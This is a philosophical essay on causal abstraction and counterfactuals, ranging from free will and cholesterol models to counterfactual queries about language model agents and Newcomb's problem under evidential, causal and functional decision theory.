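Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, thinks that List does not address the traditional problem, which is whether people have the kind of control that would justify holding them responsible. A theory can use options to explain behaviour without showing that anyone deserves blame, just as an anthropologist can explain a religious practice without justifying it. List replied in correspondence that responsibility belongs to the agential level and should be assessed there. Wright answers that responsibility might still require something that determinism rules out, and that List's argument would not reveal this. Wright's objection seems right about blame, but it matters less for choosing, since an agent needs to compare its options whether or not anyone will hold it responsible.

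Wright's other objection does bear on choice. Someone in London wonders on Friday whether to visit a friend in Manchester, and stays at home. If the laws and the past had already determined that every atom in her body would be in London on Saturday, it seems false that she could have gone. To support the link between atoms and actions, Wright imagines a deterministic machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if the atom passes through, and a green light if it misses. Once a detector has shown from an atom's velocity that it will pass through, it seems wrong to say that the green light could come on.

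A defender of List can agree with Wright about the detector. Its reading is a large-scale fact, so the coarse state after the reading differs from the one before it, and the green light is no longer possible at either level. Wright also argues from hindsight, with no detector. There, the two sides again disagree about whether we must hold the atom's exact path fixed when we say what "could" have happened.

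### What would have followed

The model identifies which acts are possible, but List acknowledges that a possible act may not be one the person can do. A beginner's state may be consistent with playing a sonata perfectly by luck, but that is hardly something she *can* do. He considers adding a requirement that the person would succeed if she tried, but sets the matter aside for simplicity.

To choose between her options, the woman also has to know what would follow from each. Suppose she wonders how well she would sleep after a coffee. Extend the histories to that night, so that she sleeps in b and lies awake in c. There are now two agential histories open to her at 9:01, one with tea and sleep, the other with coffee and a bad night. At least two physical explanations fit them:

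- Caffeine keeps her awake.
- Her body breaks caffeine down too quickly for it to affect her. A slight restlessness in her nervous system, too small to appear in a description of her psychology, both tips her towards coffee and keeps her awake.

In history b she isn't restless. Had she ordered coffee there, she would have slept badly if the caffeine is responsible, but well if the restlessness is. The agential histories and the accessibility relations between them are the same in both cases, so she can't tell from them whether to avoid the coffee.

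Adding probabilities doesn't help. List explains that a distribution over physical histories gives probabilities for the agential ones. The woman can use these to work out the probability of a bad night given coffee, which is 1 under either explanation. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should therefore avoid coffee even if it were harmless, as with smoking. Sekatskaya and Gebharter give a stranger example, in which a woman deciding between tea and coffee might pick up a glass of vodka because a neurological disorder makes her hand move by itself. If that is the only history in which she picks up the vodka, then doing so always accompanies the disorder but doesn't cause it.

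List does use counterfactuals in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, where he says that a person controls a choice only if her intention makes a difference to it. In the nearest possible worlds where she has the intention, she makes the choice, and in the nearest worlds where she lacks it, she doesn't. These counterfactuals are about how the choice depends on the intention, while Sekatskaya and Gebharter's is about how it depends on the physical past. Neither List nor these critics give a rule for working out the consequences of a choice that the person doesn't make, and their questions about freedom and responsibility don't require one.

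The tools that List borrows could help the woman, but only if she adds information. Decision theory takes the outcomes of each option as given. List also draws on the interventionist theory of causation, which would let the woman answer her question by modelling an intervention on her order, if she had the right causal diagram. But the diagram has to show whether caffeine or restlessness caused the bad night, and the agential description has no variable for restlessness.

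## Total cholesterol and a language model's actions: when a change to a coarse variable is well defined

The woman in the café couldn't work out how coffee would affect her sleep because her model left out a possible cause of her bad night. A similar problem arises when the missing detail is part of the thing someone wants to change. Medical researchers once treated total cholesterol as a single cause of heart disease, and put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) reports that some of these experiments found that higher total cholesterol led to more heart disease, and others found that it led to less.

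Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on heart disease.

### One total, two risks

Spirtes and Scheines work through the problem with invented figures in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Each kind of cholesterol is either low or high, and the total is Medium when exactly one is high.

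| HDL | LDL | Total | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

A doctor who sets a patient's total cholesterol to Medium could do so through either of two realisers, and the risk of heart disease is 0.1 under one and 0.8 under the other. In the invented population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so the overall rate of heart disease is 0.484. Setting the total to Medium could therefore put the patient's risk well below or well above that rate. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation *ambiguous*. Unlike the woman in the café, the doctor may know everything about what causes what, but setting the total to Medium still has no single effect on the patient's risk.

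They consider four replies the doctor could give: both figures, an average of the two based on prior probabilities, "can't tell", or one figure with no warning. The last is misleading, but a randomised trial that used only one drug would produce it. The results would not show that a different drug could lead to the same total cholesterol and have the opposite effect.

Spirtes and Scheines then change the risks of heart disease to 0.1 for a Low total, 0.3 for a Medium total however it comes about, and 0.8 for a High total. Setting the total to Medium now has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on another disease in the example, which has a probability of 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high. Whether setting a coarse variable has a definite effect therefore depends on which outcome is being predicted.

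A coarse counterfactual has one answer when every permitted way of making its "if" part true leads to the same coarse outcome. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) call this the "abstract invariance condition" in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, and propose a more general kind of abstraction for cases where it fails.

Whether a change to a coarse variable has a definite effect depends on which ways of making the change are permitted. Suppose a farmer has two equal fields, and an extra kilogram of fertiliser adds 3 kilograms of crop in the first field but only 1 in the second. The farmer raises the average amount of fertiliser by 1 kilogram per field. Spreading it evenly raises the average crop by 2 kilograms, putting it all on the first field raises it by 3, and putting it all on the second raises it by 1. A theorem in *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) covers linear cases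 like this one. Raising the average always has a definite effect if the farmer must spread the fertiliser evenly, but if any distribution is permitted, the effect is definite only when the fields respond equally.

The realisers also have to be interventions, not just states in which the coarse event happens. In the café, every possible physical state in which the woman orders coffee leads to a bad night, even if the coffee is harmless. So an agent needs a causal model of the details before it can apply the condition.

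### Coarsening before or after the change

Rubenstein and colleagues turn the condition into a test that compares two models of the same system. Let τ be the rule that takes each detailed state to its coarse state, as σ did for List. Let ω take each permitted detailed intervention to a coarse one. We can then predict the coarse result of a detailed intervention i by two routes:

- carry out i in the detailed model, then coarsen the result;
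- coarsen i first, then carry out ω(i) in the coarse model.

The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if the two routes always agree:

τ(P_detailed under do(i)) = P_coarse under do(ω(i)), for every permitted i

P is the probability distribution over detailed states after the intervention. Applying τ to P adds the probabilities of all detailed states that share a coarse state.

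Total cholesterol fails this test in the first version of the example. By the first route, the risk is 0.1 when i sets HDL high and LDL low, and 0.8 when i does the reverse. By the second route, both interventions become do(total = Medium), so the coarse model must give the same risk for both. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) points out that the two routes would give the same result if the outcome depended only on the sum of HDL and LDL, plus noise.

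Rubenstein and colleagues also require ω to respect the way interventions combine. Suppose the coarse variable is the sum X₁ + X₂, and X₁ is always 1 unless someone changes it. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting X₁ to 0 as well makes it 0. The second step adds to the first in the detailed model, but the two steps conflict in the coarse model because the sum can't be set to both 1 and 0 at once.

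Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, consider this definition too permissive. If neither model permits any interventions and each has only one possible starting condition, two completely unrelated models can count as exact transformations of each other. Beckers and Halpern's stricter notion, *τ-abstraction*, requires agreement under every background condition u, so that a convenient choice of probabilities can't hide a difference:

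τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i))

M_L gives the detailed state that results from intervention i in background u, M_H does the same for the coarse model, and τ_U coarsens the background. τ also determines ω, so the modeller can no longer choose it.

They illustrate abstraction with an election in which 99 voters fall into three groups of 33 and a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The coarse model records only each group's total vote and which side wins. It works for a campaign manager deciding which advertisements to run. But it has no intervention that corresponds to making the third voter vote yes, because fixing one vote doesn't determine the group's total.

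*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) suggests that changes to real coarse variables are often not well defined, because everyday causal talk is often about variables whose effects depend heavily on how someone changes them. In a small example, X₁ influences Y₁, while Y₂ influences X₂. The coarse variables are the average of the two Xs and the average of the two Ys. Raising the X average through X₁ changes the Y average, but raising it through X₂ does not. Raising the Y average through Y₂ changes the X average. So whether X causes Y or Y causes X at the coarse level depends on which component someone adjusts.

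Spirtes and Scheines give another reason to expect exact agreement to be rare. In their second version, the two realisers of Medium agree only because two probabilities happen to be equal. A standard assumption in causal inference rules out such coincidences, so they had to modify the assumption to allow this one.

### Close enough to choose by

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, accept that coarse models in science are generally inexact, and measure the error. Their main example is a climate model that replaces detailed maps of wind and sea temperature over the Pacific with a few coarse states, one of which corresponds to El Niño. For each permitted intervention and background condition, they compare the coarse state obtained by intervening in the detailed model and then coarsening the result with the one obtained by intervening in the coarse model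 directly. The coarse model's error is the largest difference between the two, and a model with an error of at most α is an α-approximate abstraction.

For cholesterol, the best single figure for a Medium total is 0.45, halfway between 0.1 and 0.8, with an error of 0.35. Low and High have one realiser each, so they add no error.

An agent can often choose well with an inexact model. If its estimate of each act's expected utility is off by at most α, and one act's estimate exceeds another's by more than 2α, then the first act is better, whichever realisers occur. By this standard, total cholesterol is too crude for most medical decisions. But a patient comparing a Medium total with a condition that carries a risk of 0.95 should prefer the Medium total, even without knowing which kind of cholesterol is high.

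Judging by the worst case can also be too strict. As Beckers and colleagues note, someone could set a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. People don't worry about this when they turn up a thermostat, and a heater with a fan will probably warm the room fairly evenly. Beckers and colleagues therefore let the modeller assign each realiser a probability. These probabilities form what they call an *intervention distribution*.

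### Averaging over realisers

Once the realisers have weights, the coarse intervention has a definite result, which is an average over the detailed ones:

P(outcome | do(X = x)) = Σᵢ w(i | x) × P(outcome | do(i))

Here w(i | x) is the probability that detailed intervention i is the one that brings about X = x. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) define an intervention on a coarse variable this way in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*. They add that the modeller still has to choose a prior over the detailed interventions, and in practice they use a uniform one.

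The choice matters a great deal in the cholesterol example:

| Source of the weights | Weight on high HDL, low LDL | Risk at Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Frequency in the population | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| A drug known to produce high HDL and low LDL | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Equal weights depend on how the modeller divides up the details, so they are less neutral than they look. If a laboratory starts to distinguish "high" from "very high" LDL, and both carry a risk of 0.8, then Medium has three realisers instead of two. Equal weights now give a risk of about 0.57, although nothing about the patients has changed.

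Frequency-based weights reflect the realisers people usually have, which may not be the ones a new treatment would produce. Looking up how many people with a Medium total have heart disease is also no substitute for intervening in general. The two methods agree here because nothing in the example influences both cholesterol and heart disease. If something did, *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) warns, the total could appear to affect an outcome with which it only shares a cause, as the barometer's needle does with the storm.

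*Ambiguous Counterfactuals*, a short post by Gietelink Oldenziel, applies averaging to the question of what a candidate's salary would have been with no education. The salary is S = aE + bX, where E is years of education and X is years of experience, and the candidate has five years of each. If the candidate would otherwise have wasted the school years, X stays at 5 and the salary is 5b. If the candidate would have worked instead, X rises to 10 and the salary is 10b. The post suggests that people in poor countries have to work if they don't go to school, while people in rich ones might play video games.

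The post then treats the answer as a distribution, with the candidate working in a third of the detailed cases and playing video games in the other two thirds. If b is $2,000 a year, the salary without education is $20,000 with probability 1/3 and $10,000 with probability 2/3, for an average of about $13,300. No candidate in the example would earn that average, and it is a reasonable estimate only for someone who doesn't know which country the candidate lives in.

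The post stipulates the weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and nothing in the salary equation supports them. An agent planning ahead often doesn't need weights. A doctor prescribes a particular drug rather than "a Medium total", so she can compare the drugs one by one. The problem is harder when the coarse event is the agent's own action and the realisers differ in how the agent came to do it. For the driverless car at the junction, going left took 15 minutes if only its program differed and 40 if the other road was closed. Averaging those figures wouldn't help the designer, who had to decide which one was relevant. In Newcomb's problem, "takes one box" has two realisers that differ in a similar way.

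### A coin and a guess

*Counterfactuals thick and thin*, by the LessWrong user Nisan, uses a coin to show that statistics can't settle what to hold fixed. Someone guesses heads and the coin lands tails. It seems obvious that the coin would still have landed tails if the guess had been tails, because changing the guess doesn't affect the coin.

But define a third variable, "match", which records whether the guess and the coin agree. In the actual case they don't. If we change the guess to tails and hold *match* fixed instead of the coin, the coin would have landed heads. This is silly, but the probabilities don't rule it out. If the coin is fair and the guess is equally likely to be heads or tails, these four cases each have a probability of 1/4:

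| Guess | Coin | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Yes |
| Heads | Tails | No |
| Tails | Heads | No |
| Tails | Tails | Yes |

The coin and the match are each independent of the guess. Someone who had only this table, without its column headings, couldn't tell which column was the physical coin.

Nisan calls a counterfactual *thin* if it is any rule of this kind that fits the probabilities. For each possible guess a, the rule has a permutation φ(a), which either leaves heads and tails alone or swaps them. If the actual guess was a and the coin landed c, then for a different guess a′ the coin would have landed:

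φ(a′)(φ(a)⁻¹(c))

If φ never swaps anything, the rule holds the coin fixed. If φ swaps the faces only when the guess is heads, the rule holds the match between guess and coin fixed. On a *thick* concept of counterfactuals, some of these rules are better than others. Pearl's concept is thick because his causal diagrams contain more than probabilities.

One commenter proposed ordering statements by simplicity and holding the simpler one fixed, but conceded that the ordering is arbitrary in the same way, because we could take "match" as basic and define the coin in terms of it. Another commenter pointed out that even the obvious answer depends on physics. If the guess comes before the toss, saying "tails" instead of "heads" might disturb the air or the hand enough to change the result. Nisan agreed that the guess should have come after the toss.

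Physical facts of this sort can determine what to hold fixed, as long as the model includes them. The resistor in *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* carries 1 milliamp at 1 volt whether a voltage supply or a current supply drives it. If an engineer doubles the resistance, the voltage supply keeps the voltage at 1 volt and the current halves, while the current supply keeps the current at 1 milliamp and the voltage doubles. The essay concludes that the model has to include the supply, since the resistor alone doesn't determine what would happen.

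### What a language model would have done

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, use coarse-graining to answer what a language model agent that acted one way in one situation would have done in another. This question is easier than what would have followed from a different action in the *same* situation, because giving a program a different input involves no contradiction. But it raises the problem of what to hold fixed.

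A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It scores every possible next token, and a random process picks one, favouring high scores. Two earlier methods, from Ravfogel and colleagues and from Chatzi and colleagues, represent this randomness as noise added to each score, and select the token with the highest total. To find a counterfactual, they infer what kind of noise would have led to the actual token, then change the prompt or the model and generate again with noise of that kind. Pona and colleagues object that this always favours the token the model actually produced, even when its meaning has changed.

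The example is a text adventure with numbered options. The agent meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, to hide. The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion and options 1 and 3 are cautious. Under the token-level method, the choice in the woods raises the probability of option 2 in the jungle, so we would infer from the agent's caution that it would have been reckless.

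Pona and colleagues instead introduce a coarse variable Y for the meaning of the action, such as "courageous" or "not courageous". Their method has three steps:

1. Observe the meaning of the actual action and infer the noise that lay behind that meaning, ignoring which token expressed it.
2. Use this noise to work out how likely each meaning is in the new situation.
3. Turn the meanings back into actions. Within each meaning, an action's weight comes from how likely the model is to choose it in the new situation.

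Suppose the model, facing the lion, would normally choose options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the second step makes caution certain. Option 2 then drops to 0 and the other two keep their ratio, so option 1 rises to 0.6 and option 3 to 0.4. One way to weight the realisers of "acts cautiously", then, is by the agent's own habits. Pona and colleagues also prove that averaging the counterfactuals over all the possible noise gives back the model's ordinary probabilities in the new situation.

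The paper tests the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures whose scenes carry labels for behaviour such as deception and physical harm. In one scene the agent chose an option labelled as causing physical harm. Given that choice, the new method raised the probability of harmful options in another scene, whereas the token-level method raised only the probability of the option with the same number. The paper gives only illustrative cases for this benchmark. The printed equations don't fully explain the result, because they carry over only the noise in assigning a meaning to an action, and here the labels leave no such noise. The shift must come from treating the choice and its label as a single random step, which the paper describes in words.

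The numerical results come from two text-generation tasks. In the first, the researchers altered the internals of GPT-2-XL so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men, and asked how 250 biographies would have read. The token-level method often changed the person's profession as well, in one case from journalist to attorney. In the second task, they replaced the last token of a Reddit comment and checked whether the continuation still expressed the same emotion. The table gives the share of cases in which the most probable meaning changed. In some runs the meanings came from a classifier trained on human labels, and in others another language model grouped the texts by topic.

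| Task and model | Source of meanings | Abstract method | Token-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-2-XL | Profession labels | 4% | 40% |
| Biographies, GPT-2-XL | Language model | 12% | 38% |
| Comments, GPT-2-XL | Emotion labels | 2% | 32% |
| Comments, Llama-3.2-1B | Emotion labels | 5% | 37% |
| Comments, GPT-2-XL | Language model | 27% | 54% |
| Comments, Llama-3.2-1B | Language model | 41% | 67% |

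The differences are large, but the test favours the abstract method because it checks the same meanings that the method tries to preserve. A fairer measure uses a separate program to compare how similar several counterfactual texts from the same starting point are to one another. The abstract method did better on this in 72% to 82% of cases. The classifiers also made mistakes. The profession classifier had an F1 score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect, and the emotion classifier only 0.63. All the models were small and are now far behind the best ones, and the method needs many samples from the model for each answer.

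A further limit is that the user has to choose the meanings. Sorting actions into "courageous" and "not courageous" makes hiding from a bear similar to running from a lion, but sorting them into "stays put" and "moves" makes them opposites and gives the same agent a different counterfactual. Pona and colleagues warn that meanings can be too coarse or too fine, and leave the balance to expert judgement or to the program that finds the groups.

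### Running the model again

Sander Beckers, who also worked on the theory of abstraction, argues for a much simpler approach. When its temperature setting is 0, a language model is, at least approximately, a deterministic function from prompts to outputs. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2026) notes that everyone agrees that, in this case, we can find out what the model would have written in answer to a different prompt by giving it that prompt.

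The dispute is about higher temperatures, where the output varies from run to run. Suppose a model answers "yes" to prompt A 30% of the time and to prompt B 50% of the time. It has just answered "yes" to A. What would it have answered to B? To treat the model as secretly deterministic, we have to add a hidden variable that decides how it responds to both prompts, and different hidden variables fit the same percentages. Adapting an example from Beckers, here are two:

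| Hidden type | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to A, "no" to B | 30% | 0% |
| "No" to A, "yes" to B | 50% | 20% |
| "Yes" to both | 0% | 30% |
| "No" to both | 20% | 50% |

Given the "yes" to A, the first version implies that the model would certainly have answered "no" to B, and the second that it would certainly have answered "yes". As with Nisan's coin, the probabilities don't show which is right.

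The actual computer has something like a hidden variable, because it generates its "random" numbers from a seed, such as the time of day. Beckers recommends ignoring the seed and treating each token as a truly random draw. If the seed depends on the time, what the model would have said to B could depend on whether it was asked on Tuesday or Wednesday, and nobody who asks about a language model cares about that. If each token is a random draw, the actual answer to A carries no information about B, and the counterfactual probability of "yes" is 50%. In practice, we run the model on the new prompt, several times if necessary.

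On this view, the noise-based methods add a bias towards the actual output. In Beckers's extreme example, a variable has 1,000 equally likely values whatever the input, yet counterfactual stability, the principle behind the bias, implies that changing the input would certainly have left the value the same. He accepts that such a bias is useful for some purposes. But it makes it harder to explain an output by finding a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different one.

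The argument also applies to the example of the bear and the lion. If the agent's choice to hide was partly a matter of chance, that chance needn't carry over to the jungle. Any steady tendency towards caution is already in the probabilities the model gives when it meets the lion. So running the model again seems the better way to find out what it would have done. Holding the meaning fixed suits other tasks, such as rewriting a biography without changing the person's job. Beckers leaves changes to the model's internal workings, like those in the biography experiment, for later work.

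At temperature 0, we can find out what a language model would do in another situation without coarse-graining. But running it again on the same prompt can't show what would have followed if it had faced the bear, because it will hide every time. We could look for a different prompt that leads it to face the bear. There may be many, such as one that describes a smaller bear or one that tells the agent to be brave. In MACHIAVELLI, the current scene and the chosen option determine the next scene, so all such prompts that change only the agent's instructions will lead to the same continuation. If another character had read those instructions beforehand and laid a trap for brave agents, the continuation would depend on which prompt we had used.

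## Newcomb's problem: two ways to vary a choice

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent one contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor that is right 99% of the time has studied her in advance. It has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing, much as the character in the text adventure laid a trap for agents it expected to be brave. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who invented it.

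| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) uses probabilities conditional on the act:

EU(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000
EU(both) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) reasons that her act can't change what is in the box. If p is the probability that it is full, then:

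EU(one box) = 1,000,000p
EU(both) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is. With these payoffs, EDT favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, so the disagreement doesn't depend on a nearly perfect predictor.

### Two realisers of one act

Suppose that the predictor scans a deterministic agent's brain on Monday, decides that evening whether to fill the opaque box, and lets her choose on Tuesday. This time the prediction is correct, and she takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. How much would she have got if she had taken only the opaque box?

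She might have had the same brain state on Monday but taken only the opaque box on Tuesday. The box would still have been empty, so she would have got nothing. Or she might have been a different sort of agent all along, with a brain state on Monday that would lead her to take only the opaque box. The scan would have shown this, and she would have got $1,000,000. We can ask the same question about an agent who takes one box.

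| | Actual winnings | Other act, changed at the last moment | Other act, by an agent with a different past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Both agents do $1,000 better by taking both boxes if only the last moment changes, and $999,000 better by taking one box if the past changes too. The result depends on the realiser, as it does when total cholesterol is set to Medium. But averaging the columns wouldn't help here, because the two sides in this debate can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about which column an agent should use.

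In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong names the two kinds of alternative. A *decision counterfactual* changes only the action and leaves the agent's past as it was. A *raw counterfactual* is a fully consistent alternative model, in which the agent and her past differ as much as the other action requires. Leong considers decision counterfactuals inconsistent, because the agent has been a two-boxer until the moment she "magically" does something else. A causal model avoids a formal contradiction by deleting the rule that connects her past to her act, but the agent in the altered model is no longer deterministic.

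Leong thinks decision counterfactuals are useful because they approximate raw ones. A shopper who buys apples may wonder what she would have paid for pears. Working out how her childhood would have had to differ for her to prefer pears would take a lot of work, and information that nobody has. Swapping the fruit and leaving her past alone gives the same price, because the shop charges everyone the same. The approximation fails when a past that fits the act would also change something in the environment that affects the result. In Newcomb's problem, a different past means a different scan, so the approximation is wrong by $1,000,000 for the agent who takes both boxes.

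This is a good account of when the two kinds of counterfactual agree, but it doesn't show that an agent should use the raw one when they disagree. A causal theorist could equally say that imagining a different person is a rough way to work out the effects of this person's act, and that this is the approximation that fails in Newcomb's problem.

Raw counterfactuals also have trouble with the smoking case, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. If a smoker with the lesion had abstained, the most natural consistent story may be that she never had the lesion. She would then probably have avoided cancer, which makes abstaining look wise even though smoking is harmless in this case. So Leong needs a way to vary the past that leads to the scan while holding fixed the past that leads to the lesion.

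Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the cases should be treated differently because the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not. They describe a test that uses only causal reasoning. If a follower of CDT is offered a binding commitment to take one box before the predictor has made its prediction, she will accept, because the commitment raises her chance of finding $1,000,000. She will refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, even if it is offered before any cancer has spread, because it doesn't affect whether she gets cancer. The test separates the predictor from the lesion, but it concerns what she should do *before* the prediction, which the two sides don't dispute.

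### Judging an act by its effects

The causal theorist says that on Tuesday the money is either in the box or not, and the agent should consider only what her act will bring about. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow describes the aim of CDT as doing your best to improve the world you are in. Taking one box gives the agent good news about Monday but doesn't improve her situation on Tuesday. On this view, the column for a different past describes what happens to a different agent.

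One-boxers reply that they are richer. In *Poor one-boxers*, Schwarz gives the usual answer, that the two groups were offered different amounts. With the sums used here, one-boxers mostly choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while two-boxers mostly choose between nothing and $1,000. Each one-boxer could have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. If one card player is dealt a better hand than another, comparing their winnings doesn't show who played better.

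Schwarz would like to add that the game could just as easily have favoured two-boxers, but such a game is hard to construct. David Lewis, a leading causal theorist, argued in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that no predictor can reliably reward people for making choices that are irrational by evidential standards. Once the predictor convincingly announces a reward for an act, doing that act is evidence of getting the reward, so EDT recommends it. The causal theorist can therefore explain why two-boxers are poor, but can't say that followers of EDT would have the same bad luck in a reversed game.

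The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view that accepts part of the one-boxer's case. On this view, a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should make herself a one-boxer beforehand, even though one-boxing will be irrational when the time comes. The view is coherent because deciding what sort of person to become is separate from deciding later what to take. Yudkowsky and Soares think this advice counts against CDT, since they expect a correct theory of choice to endorse its own continued use.

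Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the argument that taking both boxes must be right because it pays $1,000 more in each column of the first table. That comparison holds the prediction fixed while the act changes, so it assumes the causal theorist's way of imagining alternatives. If we instead hold fixed the fact that the prediction nearly always matches the act, switching from one box to two makes the agent poorer. They conclude that each method of imagining alternatives gives its own answer about which act is better "whatever else is true", and that no such answer can serve as a neutral test.

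They think another case is more damaging to CDT. Death, a perfect predictor, tells a man in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. The man, who values survival at $1,000,000, can stay or pay the equivalent of $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. Death will be wherever he goes, so he should stay and save the $1,000. But if he follows CDT, he treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so whenever he expects to be in one city, he prefers the other.

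Suppose he settles on a probability q that Death will be in Damascus. By his calculation, fleeing gives him a chance q of survival and staying gives him 1 − q, so one of the two gives him at least an even chance. Someone then offers him a truly random coin for $1. If he lets the coin decide, Death can't predict where he will go, so he has an even chance of living. He turns it down because he thinks he can do as well without it, although he also believes that without it he will certainly die.

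Anyone can buy the coin for $1, so a causal theorist can't reply that other people were offered more. The theorist could say instead that this man forms or uses his probabilities incorrectly, and some have proposed procedures for reaching a stable state of belief before choosing. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent that follows such a procedure still refuses the coin.

### Surgery on the decision function

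Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent sets F(x), the output of her decision function F given the information x she has on Tuesday. Both her act and the prediction change with this output. Yudkowsky and Soares keep the predictor's 1% error rate, so do(F(x) = one box) gives a 99% chance of a full box and do(F(x) = both) gives a 1% chance. The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as for EDT. But an agent following FDT smokes in the smoking case, because the lesion doesn't depend on the output of F.

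An obvious objection is that an agent who knows she follows FDT can be 99% sure that the box is full, and so should take the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that F had a different output. The predictor would then probably have predicted that output and left the box empty. The act on Tuesday and the prediction on Monday depend on the same function, so no signal travels back in time.

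Leong thinks FDT improves on CDT because it changes the prediction along with the act, but objects that it is still inconsistent. If F(x) is in fact "both", the agent has to suppose that the same function on the same input gives "one box". He suggests removing the contradiction by finding another function, F′, for which F′(x) really is "one box", and replacing F with it in the agent and in everything linked to her decision. F′ must resemble F in certain ways, which he doesn't specify.

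Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered a variant of FDT in which the agent asks, "What if I used a different decision function?" They rejected it because the predictor is predicting the agent's actual function, F. If we replace F with another function, F′, in the agent alone, the prediction stays the same. If we also suppose that everyone who predicts F predicts it as though it behaved like F′, we are again supposing something impossible about F.

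Leong's proposal can avoid this problem when the predictor works from a scan. In his alternative world, the scanner examines an agent who runs F′ and correctly predicts what F′ will do, so we don't have to assume anything false about F. But if the predictor had studied a copy of F in another city, changing this agent wouldn't change that copy. We would have to replace the copy too, which requires knowing which physical processes compute the same function. FDT requires the same knowledge, so Leong's proposal removes a contradiction but still needs a diagram of what depends on what.

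The contradiction may not matter much in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent's imagined alternatives to notes on scratch paper, which can help it calculate even if they don't describe a possible world. Leong accepts that an agent might reason from F(x) = "one box", with safeguards to stop it from deducing nonsense, and that this may be easier to program. He thinks the justification for this reasoning should come from consistent alternatives.

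It also matters who is comparing the alternatives. Leong begins with an observer outside the problem who asks which agent ends up with the most money. An agent who takes one box and an agent who takes both are equally consistent for that observer, who can therefore compare them without erasing any information. A causal theorist can accept the result and still deny that it settles what an agent facing the boxes should do. To turn the observer's ranking into advice, Leong needs the further claim that an agent should do what the best-placed agents do, which two-boxers reject.

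### Three places to cut

There are other possible counterfactuals besides Leong's two. In *Decision theory*, Anna Salamon lists three nodes in a causal diagram on which an agent could perform surgery. It could set its *action*, its *innards* (the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions), or the output of the *algorithm* it runs. An agent that sets its innards takes one box, because innards that lead to one-boxing also cause the predictor to fill the box.

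Whether we vary the agent's innards or its algorithm matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the other player runs the same algorithm as the agent but is far away and can't examine the agent.

| What the agent sets | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma with a distant player running the same algorithm |
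|---|---|---|
| Its action | Takes both | Defects |
| Its innards | Takes one box | Defects |
| Its algorithm's output | Takes one box | Cooperates |

Setting the innards also cuts them off from their usual causes, so the past changes only as far back as when the agent's circuitry formed. If the predictor had based its prediction on the genes or upbringing that produced the circuitry, setting the innards would not change the prediction, and the agent would take both boxes. A raw counterfactual would probably change the genes or upbringing as well.

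One commenter imagined a predictor who looks only at a coloured dot on the agent's forehead and doesn't model anyone's reasoning. A red dot has always gone with a brain fault that makes people answer "one box" to every question, and people without the fault have always taken both. The commenter thinks that all of Salamon's agents would take both boxes, and would be right to. This seems correct for an agent that sets its action or its algorithm's output. But if the fault counts as part of the innards and causes the dot, an agent that sets its innards would choose innards with the fault.

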